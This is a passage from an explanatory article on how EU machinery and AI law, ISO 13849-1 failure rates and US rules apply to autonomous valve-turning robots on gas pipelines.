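The regulation requires a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software, which must remain available for five years after each upload. For autonomous machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must also be kept for one year, twice the minimum in China's draft standard for power robots. Both records are kept solely to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. A network operator that wants to study its own near misses should therefore agree on access to the data with the maker in the purchase contract.

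### A supervisor who can mostly say stop

Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function, a remote link that sends information and alerts to a human supervisor. The supervisor need not watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive. The supervisor may use this function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state.

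That is narrower than the override people have in substations. A supervisor could not use this link to make the valve robot proceed despite a failed pressure check, or to send it to a different valve. A network operator that needs those powers would have to provide them another way, such as through a separate manual mode.

The clause allows the supervisor to act on the machine, including stopping it, only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this would disable the remote stop if the camera fogged up, just when the supervisor had most reason to use it. A careful maker would design the robot to stop by itself if the picture is lost. That fits another clause, which requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions without relying on the supervisor.

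### When an outside body must check

Makers assess most machines themselves. The regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government, to take part in the assessment if a safety function relies on machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. The body can examine a sample of the machine type, verify a single machine, or approve and monitor the maker's quality system. If the learning system is built into the robot, the body assesses only that system.

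The valve robot's planner would probably not need this assessment, because it performs no safety function and fixed code checks every command before the arm moves. The neural network that detects people does perform a safety function, so it would need the assessment. If the maker used a conventional laser scanner instead, the company could assess the scanner itself, provided it followed harmonised European standards, which EU law recognises as a way to comply. This gives makers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions.

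The regulation is less clear about networks that the maker trains once and then freezes, because its definitions do not explain "self-evolving". A maker could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves, or could treat any trained network as covered. The difference matters a great deal here because most networks that detect people do not learn on site.

### What falls to the network operator

The regulation governs the design and sale of machines. Countries may still set rules to protect workers who install and use the machines, as long as those rules do not require changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation. The company that runs the pipeline therefore has to follow national workplace law and the maker's instructions, keep its maps correct and issue work permits.

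It also legally becomes the maker if it builds a robot for its own use or makes a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the original maker did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Fitting a longer arm that could tip the robot over would probably qualify, but adding a thirteenth valve to the list would not if the maker had planned for new entries.

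There is a gap between these cases. If the company raises the pressure limit from 2 bar to 10, the risk may grow a great deal without requiring a new guard, so the company might not count as the maker. The clause that forbids dangerous changes to settings offers better protection, because it should lead the original maker to lock that limit from the start.

The law does not specify whether 2 bar is the right limit, or whether pressure is the right thing to measure. A robot that correctly enforced a 400 psi limit at San Bruno would have approved work on a pipe that burst at 386 psi. However, authorities can later require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a machine that presents a risk, even if it meets every requirement.

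### One dangerous failure in a million hours

The regulation requires reliable control systems but sets no maximum failure rate. Makers usually take one from ISO 13849-1, an international standard that sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a to e. Each level covers a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed, as when a relay that should cut power to a robot's arm sticks closed.

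If $\lambda$ is the failure rate and $h$ the number of working hours in a year, the chance that one robot's function fails during the year is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda h} \approx \lambda h = 10^{-6} \times 2{,}000 = 0.002,$$

or 1 in 500. A fleet of 500 such robots would have one failure a year on average, and a 63 percent chance of at least one in any given year. The table shows the upper end of the three strictest levels, again at 2,000 hours a year.

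| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Yearly chance for one robot | Average per year among 500 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 to 3 | Up to 1 in 167 | Up to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | Up to 1 in 500 | Up to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | Up to 1 in 5,000 | Up to 0.1 |

These figures are for one safety function. The valve robot has at least three, covering torque, pressure and people, so a fleet with all three at the upper end of level d would average three failures a year.

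A failed safety function leads to an accident only if the robot needs it before someone notices the failure. If staff test the torque stop once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for 1,000 working hours on average, so at any moment about 1 robot in 1,000 is working without a functioning stop. If the robot tests the stop at the start of each eight-hour shift, the figure falls to 1 in 250,000. Frequent testing can therefore improve safety more than moving up a level, and where applicable the regulation requires makers to let users test safety functions.

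### What the rating omits

The rate counts equipment failures, not cases where a function works correctly on wrong information. A better rating would not have helped in Lawrence, where the pressure regulators worked as designed.

Errors in records can outnumber hardware failures. Suppose each of the 500 robots turns 500 valves a year, and one order in 10,000 names the wrong valve because of a map error. The fleet would turn 25 wrong valves a year, compared with an average of one failed torque stop. Many of the 25 would do no harm, but none would be counted in the rating.

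A wrong threshold is worse than a hardware failure in one respect, because a software update can introduce the error across the whole fleet at once, whereas hardware fails in one robot at a time. ISO 13849-1 addresses design errors through rules on how engineers specify, review and test safety software, not through the failure rate. Following those rules can confirm that the robot enforces 2 bar, but whether 2 bar suits a particular pipe depends on the network operator's records and tests of the pipe.

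### The AI Act and critical infrastructure

The Machinery Regulation mainly covers people's safety. It defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a robot that closes the wrong valve and cuts off a town's gas might still comply with the regulation if nobody could have been hurt.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers part of this gap. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running certain infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the sectors as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil pipelines are not on the list, and a bridge-inspection robot may not count as part of running road traffic. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, logging and human oversight.

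For infrastructure, those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, because the July 2026 law postponed them from August 2026. A system already in use by December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Most cases depend on the meaning of "safety component". The AI Act gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example. The July law narrows the term to systems that their provider intends to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and excludes those that serve only automation, efficiency or convenience. Under this definition, a neural network that monitors a gas main for dangerous pressure is a safety component. A planner that chooses which valve to turn is not a safety component if its provider sells it as automation, even though its mistakes could do more damage.

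The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are similarly narrow. An infrastructure system must meet all of several conditions to be high-risk, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. One is that it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person approves each action.

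The July law took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, so they do not directly cover AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a machine. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might create overlaps. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

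The European Trade Union Confederation objects to this change in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, arguing that machines will lack AI-specific safeguards until 2028 and that the rules replacing the AI Act's may be weaker. The second concern is stronger because nobody has yet seen the final requirements. As for the delay, the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts, now start on the same day in August 2028. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation has some relevant rules, including outside assessment of learned safety functions, but no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data.

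### The United States

The American rules involved in the pipeline and bridge accidents apply to the infrastructure, regardless of who or what works on it. The proposed federal rule on gas pressure, for example, would apply whether a person or a robot turned a station's valves. Neither the pipeline rules nor the bridge rules require a manufacturer to prove a robot's safety functions before selling it, though other federal or state laws may set requirements for robots. An American utility that wants the proof Europe will require can ask for it in the purchase contract, including the failure rate of each safety function and access to the logs.
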